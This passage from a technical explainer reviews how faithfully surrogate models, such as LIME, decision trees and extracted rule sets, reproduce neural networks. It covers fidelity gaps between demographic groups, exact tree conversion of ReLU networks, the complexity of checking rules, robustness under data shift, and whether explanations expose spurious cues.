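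This explains why the surrogate did worse than the network, but not why it did worse than the ordinary linear model. With enough data, the best linear copy of a network is also the best linear fit to the true values, unless the network's errors follow a linear pattern. The drop from 0.78 to 0.67 therefore probably came from errors that the surrogate copied from the network, as a faithful surrogate should, or from details of how Eshbaugh fitted the models.

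In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network to predict California house prices using only data from the middle 80% of the income range, then tested the network and a linear surrogate inside and outside that range. The surrogate's R² against the network was about 0.65 in both the middle range and the richest 10%, but only 0.29 in the poorest 10%. The surrogate predicted prices much less accurately than the network in the middle range, with a root mean squared error of 0.72 compared with 0.52, but more accurately in the richest 10%, with an error of 0.84 compared with 0.93. Because fidelity was almost the same in these two ranges, it could not be used to detect that the surrogate had become more accurate than the network.

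### Fidelity for different groups of people

An average can also hide worse explanations for some groups of people. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested LIME, SHAP, small decision trees and generalized additive models, which add up one curve per feature. They used four data sets and measured two kinds of gap:

- *Gap from average*: overall fidelity minus the fidelity for the worst-served group.
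- *Gap between groups*: the difference in fidelity between two groups, averaged over all pairs if there are more than two.

The table gives the gaps in label agreement for neural networks, in percentage points.

| Prediction (groups compared) | LIME, from average | LIME, between groups | Tree, from average | Tree, between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (sex) | 6.9 | 20.6 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
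| Passing the bar exam (five racial groups) | 21.4 | 12.2 | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care (sex) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending (two racial groups) | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 |

Overall fidelity was above 85% in every case, so the average did not reveal the gaps of 12 and 21 points between groups. When the model was a logistic regression, which is much easier for a linear surrogate to copy, LIME's gap was never more than 2.4 points.

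The group with the least faithful explanations can be the majority, as men were in the income data. Fidelity for men was below the overall average by about a third of the gap between men and women, so women made up only about a third of the people.

SHAP had no gaps when it used every feature, because its surrogate always matches the model exactly at the explained input. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited it to fewer features, as people often do to keep explanations short. A gap can also be zero because the models make trivial predictions. In one test on the bar exam data, removing all features that carried information about race made every model predict the same result for everyone. The surrogates matched the networks perfectly for all groups without explaining anything.

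Equal label agreement across groups can also mislead someone who uses the surrogate to check a network for discrimination. Suppose a network approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and the surrogate wrongly refuses 5% of the men and wrongly approves 5% of the women. Its fidelity is 95% for both groups, but it approves 55% of men and 45% of women, so its gap is only half the network's 20 points. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, the surrogate misstates the difference in approval rates by exactly the difference between its average signed errors for the two groups, with wrong refusals and wrong approvals counted in opposite directions.

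They also tried to close the gaps. For LIME, they fitted the formula twice, giving more weight the second time to examples the first fit had misclassified. This reduced the gaps for neural networks on three data sets but not on the reoffending data, and gaps of 1 to 2 points often remained. For trees, balancing the number of training examples from each group had no consistent effect.

### Why the gaps arise

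The obvious explanation is that some groups have too few examples. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes healthcare research in which LIME and SHAP had significantly lower fidelity for minority patients, which the researchers linked to underrepresentation in the training data. But Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, found that the number of examples mattered little in simulations. They explained neural networks with LIME and changed one property of the data at a time:

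| Property of the data | Largest gap between groups (points) |
|---|---|
| The outcome depends on the features differently in each group | 27.6 |
| Training data lack part of one group's range | 4.5 |
| One group has few training examples | 1.6 |
| The network lacks a relevant feature | 1.6 |

The largest gap arose when the groups followed different patterns and the network's inputs did not include group membership. Adding group membership reduced the gap to 5.9 points. In two of the other simulations, where group membership had no direct effect on the outcome, adding it made the gaps larger. Removing sex or race from a network's inputs therefore doesn't reliably make its explanations fairer.

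Mhasawade and colleagues also ran tests on real income data from the Adult set, with equal numbers of men and women. The gap for neural networks was between 6.7 and 7.8 points. Balagopalan and colleagues found a gap of 20.6 points with the same data set and LIME, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the features, the network and LIME's settings.

Other researchers have confirmed that gaps occur. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) examined six explanation methods and found gaps more likely with complex, non-linear models. Dhaini and colleagues tested six methods on five language models, partly with pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words, such as "he" and "she". All six methods showed significant gender differences on measures such as comprehensiveness, even when the researchers trained the models only on balanced data. These tests score lists of important words,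 not a surrogate's predictions, so their results aren't directly comparable with the gaps above.

It is less clear whether the gaps harm anyone. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who relies on explanations, and estimated that unequal fidelity could cause over 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 law school applicants. They based the officer's behavior on user studies of a different task, and say the result needs testing with real people.

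### What a fidelity report should state

Burger recommends giving several separate figures instead of one combined score, because the right way to weight them depends on the application. No single threshold makes a surrogate acceptable for every use. A useful report would state at least the following:

- The inputs: whether they are real cases or perturbations, how they were chosen, and how many break known constraints. They should not be the inputs used to fit the surrogate.
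- The reference predictor: its score on the same inputs, by the same measure. A constant answer is the minimum, and a readable model trained directly on the data is more informative.
- The error near the case: for a local surrogate, the difference from the network at the explained input and in a stated region around it, with the number of test inputs in that region.
- The error by subgroup: the fidelity and the number of cases for each group, along with the average signed error if anyone will use the surrogate to compare how the network treats them.

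## Can a tree or rule set match a network exactly and stay readable?

A surrogate that matches the network on every input has perfect fidelity on any evaluation distribution. Such surrogates exist for a large class of networks, and several programs can build them, but they are rarely short enough to read.

### Turning a ReLU network into a tree

Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU) instead of the logistic function. It passes on a positive net input unchanged and turns a negative one into 0:

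ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Once we know which units are on, the network reduces to one linear formula in the inputs. All inputs that switch on the same units form a region, and each region has its own formula.

Two hidden ReLU units are enough for the two-of-three function:

- h₁ = ReLU(a + b + c − 1)
- h₂ = ReLU(a + b + c − 2)
- output = h₁ − h₂

| a + b + c | Units that are on | Output |
|---|---|---|
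| 1 or less | none | 0 |
| above 1, up to 2 | h₁ | a + b + c − 1 |
| above 2 | h₁ and h₂ | 1 |

The equivalent tree first tests whether a + b + c is above 1 and, if it is, whether the sum is above 2. Each of its three leaves holds one of the formulas. The tree matches the network on all eight yes/no inputs and on fractional inputs such as a = 0.4.

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feed-forward ReLU network has an exact tree of this kind. The tree tests the hidden units one at a time, starting with the first layer. The path to each test determines which earlier units are on, so the next unit's net input is a linear formula in the original inputs, and the tree checks whether it is above 0. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) extends the construction to convolutional and recurrent networks and to other activation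 functions made of straight pieces. If the hidden units are logistic, the tree can only approximate the network.

Each test in these trees can involve every input feature, whereas a test such as "age > 50" involves only one. For a network with 50 inputs, a single test may use a weighted sum of 50 terms, and so may the formula in each leaf.

### How fast the tree grows

A tree with one test per hidden unit can have up to 2ⁿ leaves for a network with n hidden units. Monke and colleagues' example network has five hidden units, in layers of two and three, so its tree can have up to 32 leaves. With twenty hidden units, the tree could have about a million.

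Some combinations can't occur. In the two-of-three network, h₂ is never on while h₁ is off, so there are three regions instead of four. For a single hidden layer with n units and d inputs, geometry limits the number of regions to

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

Ten units with two inputs can therefore create at most 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 regions. With ten inputs, all 1,024 combinations are possible.

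A network can be much smaller than the equivalent tree because the tree has to repeat a unit's test in every branch that uses it. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) introduces networks in which M units represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves.

*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) describes an early conversion program, EC-DT, which produces trees whose size grows exponentially with the network. Monke and colleagues' program, RENTT, builds only the branches that at least one training example reaches, so the tree can't have more leaves than training examples. On three small data sets, RENTT's running time grew roughly as the number of hidden units to the power 1.3 to 1.5, compared with about 19 for EC-DT. By extrapolation, RENTT would need between 3 and 30 minutes and up to 630 gigabytes of memory to convert a network with 10,000 hidden units.

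The saving weakens the guarantee because a new input may fall in a region that no training example reached, and RENTT then has to add a branch for it. Monke and colleagues concede that the trees may be too complex to understand, so they condense the leaf formulas into feature importances. A single list of importances for the whole data set is short, but unlike the leaf formulas, it cannot be used to calculate the network's output.

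### Proving one rule at a time

A rule can be exactly right without covering every input. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995) uses validity interval analysis to look for individual rules that provably hold. The method gives each unit an interval that must contain its activation. To prove a rule, it assumes that the rule fails and looks for a contradiction.

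An example rule for the ReLU network above is "IF a = 1 AND b = 1 THEN 1". Condition c can have any value from 0 to 1, and the class is 1 when the output is above 0.5.

1. Suppose the rule fails, so the output is at most 0.5.
2. With a and b at 1, h₁ lies between 1 and 2, and h₂ between 0 and 1. Judging by these intervals alone, h₁ − h₂ could be as low as 0, so there is no contradiction yet.
3. Work backward from the output. It can be at most 0.5 only if h₁ is at most 1.5 and h₂ is at least 0.5.
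4. The limit on h₁ requires c to be at most 0.5, and the limit on h₂ requires c to be at least 0.5. So c must be exactly 0.5.
5. Work forward again. With c = 0.5, the output is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, which contradicts step 1. The rule holds.

In larger networks, Thrun finds each limit by linear programming, a standard way to maximize or minimize a linear formula under linear constraints. Thrun's method can handle logistic units because it only has to convert an interval for a unit's activation into one for its net input.

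Every rule the method accepts is true of the network for all inputs the rule covers, which testing on a sample cannot establish. But the method analyzes the layers separately, so it can fail to prove a correct rule. To find rules, Thrun starts from a single input and widens the intervals as long as the proof succeeds.

He tested this on a network that modeled a robot arm with five joints. The rules had to separate safe joint positions from those in which the arm would hit the table. One rule needed only two conditions, that joint 2 is at most 90.5° and joint 3 at most 27.3°, and it covered 17.1% of all positions. Such general rules soon ran out:

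| Number of rules | Share of positions covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

Each rule describes a box, but the boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved. The boxes must therefore get smaller toward the boundary, and no finite number of them covers every position. Thrun doubted that any technique could turn arbitrary networks into compact and accurate rule sets, and wrote that "neural networks are their own best description".

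### Exact rules for categorical inputs

Boxes can cover every possible input if each feature has only a few possible values. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) uses this to extract a complete rule list from ReLU networks with two classes. For each unit in the first layer, it lists the combinations of feature values that switch the unit on and the linear formula that then applies. It merges these lists layer by layer until it has the combinations that give class 1. The paper's example, a small network that judges whether a tomato is ripe, reduces to two rules for "ripe", one for medium-sized red tomatoes and one for big red tomatoes.

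Every rule must mention the features in a fixed order, without skipping any, so that merging is fast. This splits some rules. For two-of-three, the rule "b and c" skips a, so the program uses "a and b", "a and not b and c", and "not a and b and c". The list has eight terms instead of six.

Lal and Mithal tested networks with two hidden layers of six and three units. The full lists had 100% fidelity by construction. The researchers also made shorter lists by dropping every rule that no training example satisfied, and compared them with a tree trained on the network's labels. (They call the tree Trepan, but it made no queries.)

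| Data set | Possible inputs | Rules in exact list | Rules in short list | Fidelity of short list | Fidelity of short list on network's errors | Fidelity of tree on network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 85.5% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% | 90.4% |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% | 87.5% |
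| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% | 38.5% |

Even with nine hidden units, the exact lists are too long to read through. The short list for the income data keeps nearly all the fidelity with 4% of the rules, but 553 rules is still a lot. On the nursery data, dropping only 38 of 280 rules left a list with 98.5% overall fidelity that reproduced only about half of the network's errors. The dropped rules seemed unnecessary on the training data but were needed for many of the test cases the network got wrong. The last row is less reliable because its percentages are consistent with only 13 errors in total.

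### One tree for a whole forest

Exact conversion is also possible for tree ensembles such as random forests. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) look for the smallest single tree that gives the same class as the ensemble on every possible input. Each tree in the ensemble compares single features with fixed thresholds. The thresholds from all the trees divide the input space into boxes, and the ensemble assigns a single class to each box.

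The algorithm finds the smallest tree for a group of boxes by trying the possible first splits and combining the smallest trees for the two parts. It stores each result so it never solves the same part twice. Vidal and colleagues applied it to forests of ten trees, each with at most eight leaves, on six data sets with 7 to 17 features. The table shows the number of leaves for three of the data sets and the average for all six.

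| Data set | Forest | Exact tree with least depth | Exact tree with fewest leaves | Least-depth tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 890 | 36 |
| FICO credit | 47 | 71 | 39 | 16 |
| HTRU2 | 43 | 20 | 12 | 13 |
| Average of six | 51 | 567 | 227 | 33 |

On HTRU2, the exact tree is much smaller than the forest, so requiring an exact match doesn't always make the result harder to read. On the breast cancer data, even the exact tree with the fewest leaves has 890 of them, and finding it took about 23 minutes. Most of its branches distinguish cases that never appear in the training data. Pruning removes any split that has no training examples on one side. The pruned trees are no longer guaranteed to give the same answers as the forest, but their average accuracy hardly changes (80.3% instead of 80.4%).

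The running time grows exponentially with the number of features. Vidal and colleagues also offer a faster version, whose tree is guaranteed to give identical answers but not to be the smallest possible. This version took under a minute on data with 50 features. Neither version works directly on a neural network, because a network's regions usually have sloping edges and so aren't boxes.

### Why a short rule can be hard to check

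Golea (1996), in *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying*, studied how much computation rule extraction requires. Finding the *shortest* rule set is hard, as a simple case shows. If a network never outputs 1, its shortest rule set is just "ELSE 0", so a program that always found the shortest set would also reveal whether any input makes the network output 1. Answering that question for arbitrary networks is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also solve a huge range of other problems that have no known fast solution. Vidal and colleagues prove that finding the smallest tree that matches an ensemble is also NP-hard, and so is checking that a given tree matches the ensemble on every input.

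Checking a single rule can be just as hard. Wurm (2025) proves in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that this problem is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks and for networks of on/off units. One counterexample refutes a rule and is quick to check, but no known method can quickly confirm every true rule, because confirming a rule requires ruling out every possible counterexample.

Wurm's proof for ReLU networks uses a short rule, "IF every input is between 0 and 1 THEN the output is below 1". The rule is hard to check because the network encodes a logic puzzle. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and a solution must make all of them true. The network has one unit for each clause, and its output unit adds up the clause units and subtracts one less than the number of clauses. With three clauses, the output is ReLU(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − 2), which reaches 1 only if all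 three clause units do. The rule therefore holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ candidate solutions to exclude.

These are worst-case results, and a trained network may be much easier to check than one built to encode a puzzle. Vidal and Ferry stress that NP-hard problems are often solvable in practice. They report that programs for one important class of these problems are a thousand to a million times faster than in the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware.

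Wurm also proves a limit that holds regardless of computing power. It concerns rules that each give a range for a ReLU network's numerical output under certain conditions. A finite set of such rules can determine the output for every input only if the network is constant. Where the output changes with the input, a slightly different network can satisfy all the same rules. The result doesn't apply to trees with a formula in each leaf, or to rules that only have to predict a class.

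### When a small tree is enough

Readers may accept a small error in exchange for a small tree. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask when this exchange is available for a yes/no function. They fix a simple family of tests for the tree to use, such as comparisons of single features with thresholds. They then prove that exactly one of three statements is true:

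- For some distribution of inputs, no tree gets arbitrarily close to the function.
- Trees can get arbitrarily close for every distribution, but no formula based on the desired accuracy alone limits how deep they must be.
- There is one fixed depth that is enough for every distribution and every desired accuracy.

Their example is a disk in the plane, with "yes" inside and "no" outside. If the tests can only use the horizontal coordinate, the first statement holds, because the tree can't distinguish a point in the disk from one directly above it. If the tests can use any straight line, the second holds, because a polygon can approximate the disk but needs more sides as the inputs concentrate near the edge.

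The third statement holds if there is a gap around the disk where no inputs fall. The tree then only needs a polygon whose edges stay inside the gap. For a disk of radius 1, 8 sides are enough if the gap is 0.1 wide, 23 if it is 0.01 wide, and 71 if it is 0.001 wide.

The same classification applies to the boundary "income + savings > 9.5". A tree that can test sums needs one test. A tree limited to single features falls under the second statement, because there is no limit to how many small steps it can need for inputs close to the line. If the tests can be arbitrary linear formulas, a ReLU classifier always falls under the third statement, since an exact tree of fixed depth exists. But that tree may be far too deep to read, and the theory does not provide a way to find it.

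### How simple are the rules for each layer?

Another way to keep rules short is to describe each unit only in terms of the layer below it. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, measured how well m-of-n rules can do this. For each unit, their program chooses thresholds that divide its activation and its inputs into "on" and "off". It sorts the inputs by the size of their weights and tries every rule of the form "at least M of the first N", reversing the conditions for inputs with negative weights. It keeps the rule with the lowest value of

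error + β × complexity

The error is how often the rule and the unit disagree, and β sets the penalty for long rules. The complexity is

log[M × C(N, M)] / log(largest possible value of M × C(N, M))

Writing an M-of-N rule as plain if-then rules takes M × C(N, M) terms. For two-of-three, this is 2 × 3 = 6, the most for any M-of-N rule on three inputs. Its complexity is therefore 1, the highest value, even though it can be written as a single M-of-N test.

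The rules worked well for the final layer of three image classifiers:

| Data set | Agreement with β = 0 | Complexity | Agreement with β = 0.1 | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olivetti faces | 100% | 0.03 | 99.9% | 0.024 |
| MNIST digits | 99.6% | 0.70 | 98.7% | 0.06 |
| Fashion MNIST | 99.3% | 0.28 | 98.8% | 0.06 |

Some of the rules used only 3 of 128 units. They still leave most of the network unexplained, including what those units respond to.

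The inner layers were harder to describe. On MNIST, the rules had errors of 6.1% at a complexity of 0.144 in one network and 6.6% at 0.18 in another. In some layers, the error stayed substantial however complex the rules became. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suspect that the units in these layers have many inputs that barely matter individually but matter a lot together. They measured each layer using the network's real activations, so these figures exclude any errors passed on from the layers below.

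Part of the error may come from the search, which doesn't try every combination of inputs. On a small network that evaluates cars, the m-of-n rules agreed with the first hidden layer 90.3% of the time. CORELS, a program that searches for optimal rule lists, reached 93.4% with rules of similar complexity, so a better search removed only about a third of the error.

The final layer isn't always simple either. In one MNIST network, the researchers trained the lower layers to reproduce the images and then trained a classifier on top. They found no accurate rules of any complexity for its final layer.

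They conclude that rule extraction "may be impossible" as a general way to explain a network's internal logic, but that it can help explain parts of a network. The evidence is strongest for m-of-n rules with one threshold per unit, and other forms of rule might do better. In *Layerwise Symbolic Knowledge Extraction from Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Odense argues that networks and logical systems can perform the same computations and differ mainly in complexity.

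### Which form suits which function?

The length of an exact copy depends on its form as well as on the function. The table gives sizes that are enough to copy each of five functions exactly. The rules describe class 1 and leave class 0 as the default. The linear formula predicts class 1 when its value is above a threshold.

| Function | Plain if-then rules | Tree with single-feature tests | Tree with m-of-n tests | Linear formula with a threshold |
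|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of nine conditions hold | 9 terms | 9 tests | 1 test | exact |
| At least five of nine hold | 630 terms | 251 tests | 1 test | exact |
| An odd number of nine hold | 2,304 terms | 511 tests | 9 tests | impossible |
| If a holds, then b; otherwise c | 4 terms | 3 tests | 2 tests | impossible |
| Income + savings > 9.5 | never exact | never exact | never exact | exact |

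The third function is a larger version of the XOR problem. DeepRED needed 1,024 terms for the smaller version. A tree can represent the larger one with nine m-of-n tests if it can count the same conditions repeatedly, but Trepan doesn't allow a tree to reuse features.

A linear formula is a natural choice when the features' effects add up. It fails when one condition determines which of the others matter, as in the fourth function, but a tree handles that case well. Plain rules suit a class that arises in a few separate ways, each with few conditions. M-of-n tests save the most space when how many conditions hold matters more than which ones.

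No form of description is short for every function. With 30 yes/no conditions, there are 2 to the power 2³⁰ possible functions, so most take about a billion bits to write down in any language. The functions that networks learn are not random, and many may have a short description in some form. Since nobody knows in advance which form that is, it makes sense to fit several and compare their fidelity at a length people can read. If all of them fit badly, the network may have no short description in those forms, or the search may have missed it.

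## What follows when the surrogate and the network disagree?

On the DNA promoter data, Craven and Shavlik's networks classified 90.6% of test cases correctly and Trepan's trees 87.6%, and the two agreed on 85.7%. These figures show how often each was right when they disagreed. There are only two classes, so in every disagreement exactly one of them is right. Let N be the percentage of cases where only the network is right, and T the percentage where only the tree is right:

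N + T = 100 − 85.7 = 14.3

N − T = 90.6 − 87.6 = 3.0

The solution is N = 8.65 and T = 5.65, so the network was right in about 60% of the disagreements and the tree in about 40%. A disagreement alone therefore doesn't show which of them is wrong. In these cases the tree also can't explain the network's answer, because the tests on the tree's path lead to the other class.

The same calculation works for all four of Craven and Shavlik's data sets. The figures are percentages of test cases.

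| Data set | Disagreement | Only network right | Only tree right | Both wrong | Disagreement if mistakes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | 14.3 | 8.65 | 5.65 | 3.75 | 19.5 |
| Protein coding | 7.6 | 5.15 | 2.45 | 3.45 | 13.5 |
| Heart disease | 5.9 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 13.9 | 28.1 |
| Voting | 4.1 | 2.75 | 1.35 | 6.45 | 15.6 |

The last column shows how often two classifiers with the same accuracies would disagree if their mistakes were independent. On the promoter data this is 19.5%, not far above the actual 14.3%, so the trees and networks agreed largely because both were usually right.

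Disagreements can still lead a reviewer to the network's mistakes. On the promoter data, the network was wrong in 40% of the cases where the tree disagreed with it, but in 4% of the cases where the tree agreed. Rechecking the disputed cases would find 60% of the network's mistakes on the promoter data, but only 10% on the heart data.

### Mismatches that a fidelity score can miss

Anyone who can run both models will notice when their outputs differ for the case at hand. Other mismatches are harder to see. The table gives examples for the two-of-three network.

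| Mismatch | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Different outputs on the case at hand | "Output whatever a is" gives 0 for (0, 1, 1), but the network gives 1 | Comparing the two outputs |
| Same outputs on the data, different outputs on unusual inputs | c holds in all the data, so "a or b" is always right there, but it fails on (1, 0, 0) | An input without c |
| Same outputs for different reasons | The network ignores a fourth condition, d, but d happens to equal its output in all the data, so "output d" has perfect fidelity | Changing d alone |
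| Several equally good surrogates with different reasons | a and b are equal in all the data, so "output a" and "output b" both have perfect fidelity | An input where a and b differ |

If the surrogate and the network compute different functions, they will give different outputs for at least one input, although that input may never occur in practice. If they compute the same function in different ways, as the single-unit and two-hidden-unit versions of the two-of-three network do, only someone who looks inside them can tell them apart.

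### Unfamiliar inputs

Friedman and colleagues, whose simplified models failed on new bracket patterns, ran a similar test on computer code. They trained small language models to predict the next character in Java functions, then simplified one attention head at a time. Attention heads determine which earlier characters influence the prediction.

The simplified models agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the training data. The gap was larger when the model had to close a bracket or repeat a name from earlier in the function. For repeated names, simplifying one head, which seems to copy earlier text, lowered agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. There was no clear gap on Java functions with deeper nesting than in training, so unfamiliar inputs don't always lower agreement.

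Friedman and colleagues suggest that a simplification may keep only the features that the network represents most strongly. Those features can be enough for familiar inputs, but unfamiliar inputs depend on weaker features that the simplification drops. A surrogate tree has a similar weakness if its builder prunes every branch that no training example reaches.

*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives an example of how a surrogate can fail when the data change. A model outputs 1 when x₂ is at least 0, and its surrogate outputs 1 when x₁ is at least 0. As long as the two features are perfectly correlated, fidelity is 100%. If they become independent, and each is at least 0 half the time, fidelity falls to 50%. Such changes matter because people often want an explanation to judge whether a model will work somewhere else, such as in another hospital.

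Their method, ROPE, builds surrogates that should survive such changes. It chooses the surrogate g that minimizes

average over x of [ max over δ in Δ of L(g(x + δ), f(x + δ)) ]

where f is the network, L is the loss and Δ is a set of allowed changes, each of which alters a few features by a limited amount. In the example, a change that moves x₁ below 0 and leaves x₂ alone flips the surrogate's output but not the model's. ROPE therefore penalizes that surrogate, even though it fits the original data perfectly. Lakkaraju and colleagues also prove a guarantee for numerical outputs. If the average worst-case error is at most ε, then changing a single feature by an allowed amount has the same effect on the surrogate as on the network, to within 2ε on average.

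The ROPE experiments used data about bail, high-school graduation and diabetes. Each data set covered two places, such as two states or two school districts. The surrogates were built on data from one place and tested on data from the other. The table shows the percentage of labels on which each surrogate agreed with a five-layer neural network, first in the original place and then in the new one.

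| Surrogate | Bail | Graduation | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 79 → 64 | 68 → 57 | 81 → 69 |
| SHAP | 76 → 66 | 67 → 59 | 83 → 68 |
| MUSE (rule sets) | 75 → 59 | 66 → 51 | 79 → 61 |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 61 → 59 | 57 → 57 | 70 → 68 |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 82 → 77 | 73 → 71 | 84 → 78 |

The single logistic regression lost the least fidelity, but its fidelity was low to begin with. ROPE with several rule sets had the highest fidelity in both places, so on these data robustness did not worsen the original fit. Even so, it disagreed with the network on 22% to 29% of cases in the new place. LIME and SHAP are not designed as global surrogates, so Lakkaraju and colleagues adapted them by selecting a few local formulas and applying the nearest one to each new case.

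In another test, the models to be explained were readable, so the researchers could compare the surrogate's contents with the original's. On the bail data, ROPE recovered about 6.2 of the original model's rules, compared with 4.4 for MUSE. However, ROPE protects only against the changes in Δ, and a user who doesn't know how the new place differs can't be sure that Δ covers the difference.

### Same answers, different reasons

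*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a case where a surrogate could give a false reason for a prediction, with serious consequences. Many models that predict whether released prisoners will be rearrested use age and criminal history but not race. In Rudin's data, race is correlated with both, so a surrogate could predict such a model's outputs fairly well from race, and a defendant could be told that race was the reason.

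Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US courts. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. A score that doesn't use race can still affect racial groups very differently, and removing race from its inputs would not fix that.

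Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured a similar mismatch between language models in *Surrogate Fidelity*. They wanted to know whether researchers can study an open model in place of a closed one, so their stand-ins are other language models rather than simpler, readable surrogates. They gave eleven models yes/no questions from the BoolQ benchmark and compared how strongly each favored "yes". They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and compared how much each deletion changed the answer. For a typical pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.72 for the answers but only 0.45 for the effects of the deletions.

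The models agreed on answers partly because both were often right. For one pair, Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the squared correlation fell from 0.66 over all questions to 0.42 and 0.35 when the researchers grouped the questions by correct answer. When both models answered correctly, the gap between the two kinds of agreement could reverse. The promoter trees and networks also agreed partly because both were usually right, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they reached their answers in the same way.

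Examining the models' attention patterns, which show how much each part of the prompt contributes to a model's internal calculations, did not settle the matter. The patterns were very similar across the open models, but they were almost unrelated to what happened when the researchers deleted a sentence.

### When several surrogates fit equally well

A *Rashomon set* contains all the models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest found. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applies the idea to models that predict outcomes, which can be equally accurate and still give different explanations for the same prediction. The idea also applies to surrogates if "error" means disagreement with the network. Burger's experiment found several surrogates in such a set, and the most important feature often changed between them while fidelity hardly did.

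*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that equally good models can have noticeably different attribution maps, which show how much each part of an input matters. The differences tended to be largest between models that began training from different random weights. These maps may all be correct, because the models may work differently. But explanation methods also disagreed on the same model and input. Those explanations may describe different neighborhoods of the input, or at least one of them may be wrong.

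Of the practitioners interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. In 86% of the responses to the paper's online study, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favorite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

A better approach is to run the network on inputs for which the competing surrogates give different outputs. For "output a" and "output b", two such inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1). The two-of-three network outputs 0 for the first, which rules out "output a", and 1 for the second, which rules out "output b". Only c changed between them, so c matters too. With real data, a suitable input may be hard to find. Hardly any tumor has a large radius and a small perimeter, for example, so realistic cases can't show which of the two a network uses. The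 difference would still matter if a faulty instrument misreported one of them.

### Can explanations reveal a cue that nobody suspects?

A spurious cue is a feature, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, that predicts the right answer in the available data but has no real connection to that answer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test data often contain the same cue as the training data, so a network that relies on it still gets a high test score. An explanation should help here, but the user may not know what to look for.

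Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In each training set, they added one of three cues to a single class: a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then needed to confirm that the network had learned the cue, so they defined a spurious score:

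spurious score = share of inputs that switch to the cue's class when someone adds the cue

The calculation uses only inputs that lack the cue and that the network puts in another class. If adding a tag switches 180 of 200 such X-rays, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as relying on a cue if its score for that cue was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores for all three cues were below 0.1.

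They explained both kinds of network using gradient-based maps, a ranking of the most influential training examples, and TCAV, a method that measures the influence of concepts chosen by the user. On tagged images, the maps usually highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they often did so when the network ignored it too. On images without the tag, the maps gave no clear sign that anything was wrong. Both the maps and TCAV had trouble with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

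The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. For networks that relied on a cue, the median ratings were as follows:

| Explanation shown | Not warned about possible cues | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient-based map | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |

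Explanations made people more cautious, but only those who received a warning and saw TCAV explanations clearly rejected the faulty networks. The study did not include LIME or extracted rules. LIME's list of image patches could include a tag, but it can't represent a blurred background or a sepia tone.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations contain more information about cues than people notice. For each of three cues, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier to tell from an explanation whether the network relied on the cue, and tested it on explanations from other networks. On simple drawings of shapes, the classifier was right 71% to 89% of the time, depending on the cue and the type of explanation, compared with 50% for guessing. This isn't a practical way to detect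 unknown cues, because the classifier was trained on networks already known to rely on the cue.

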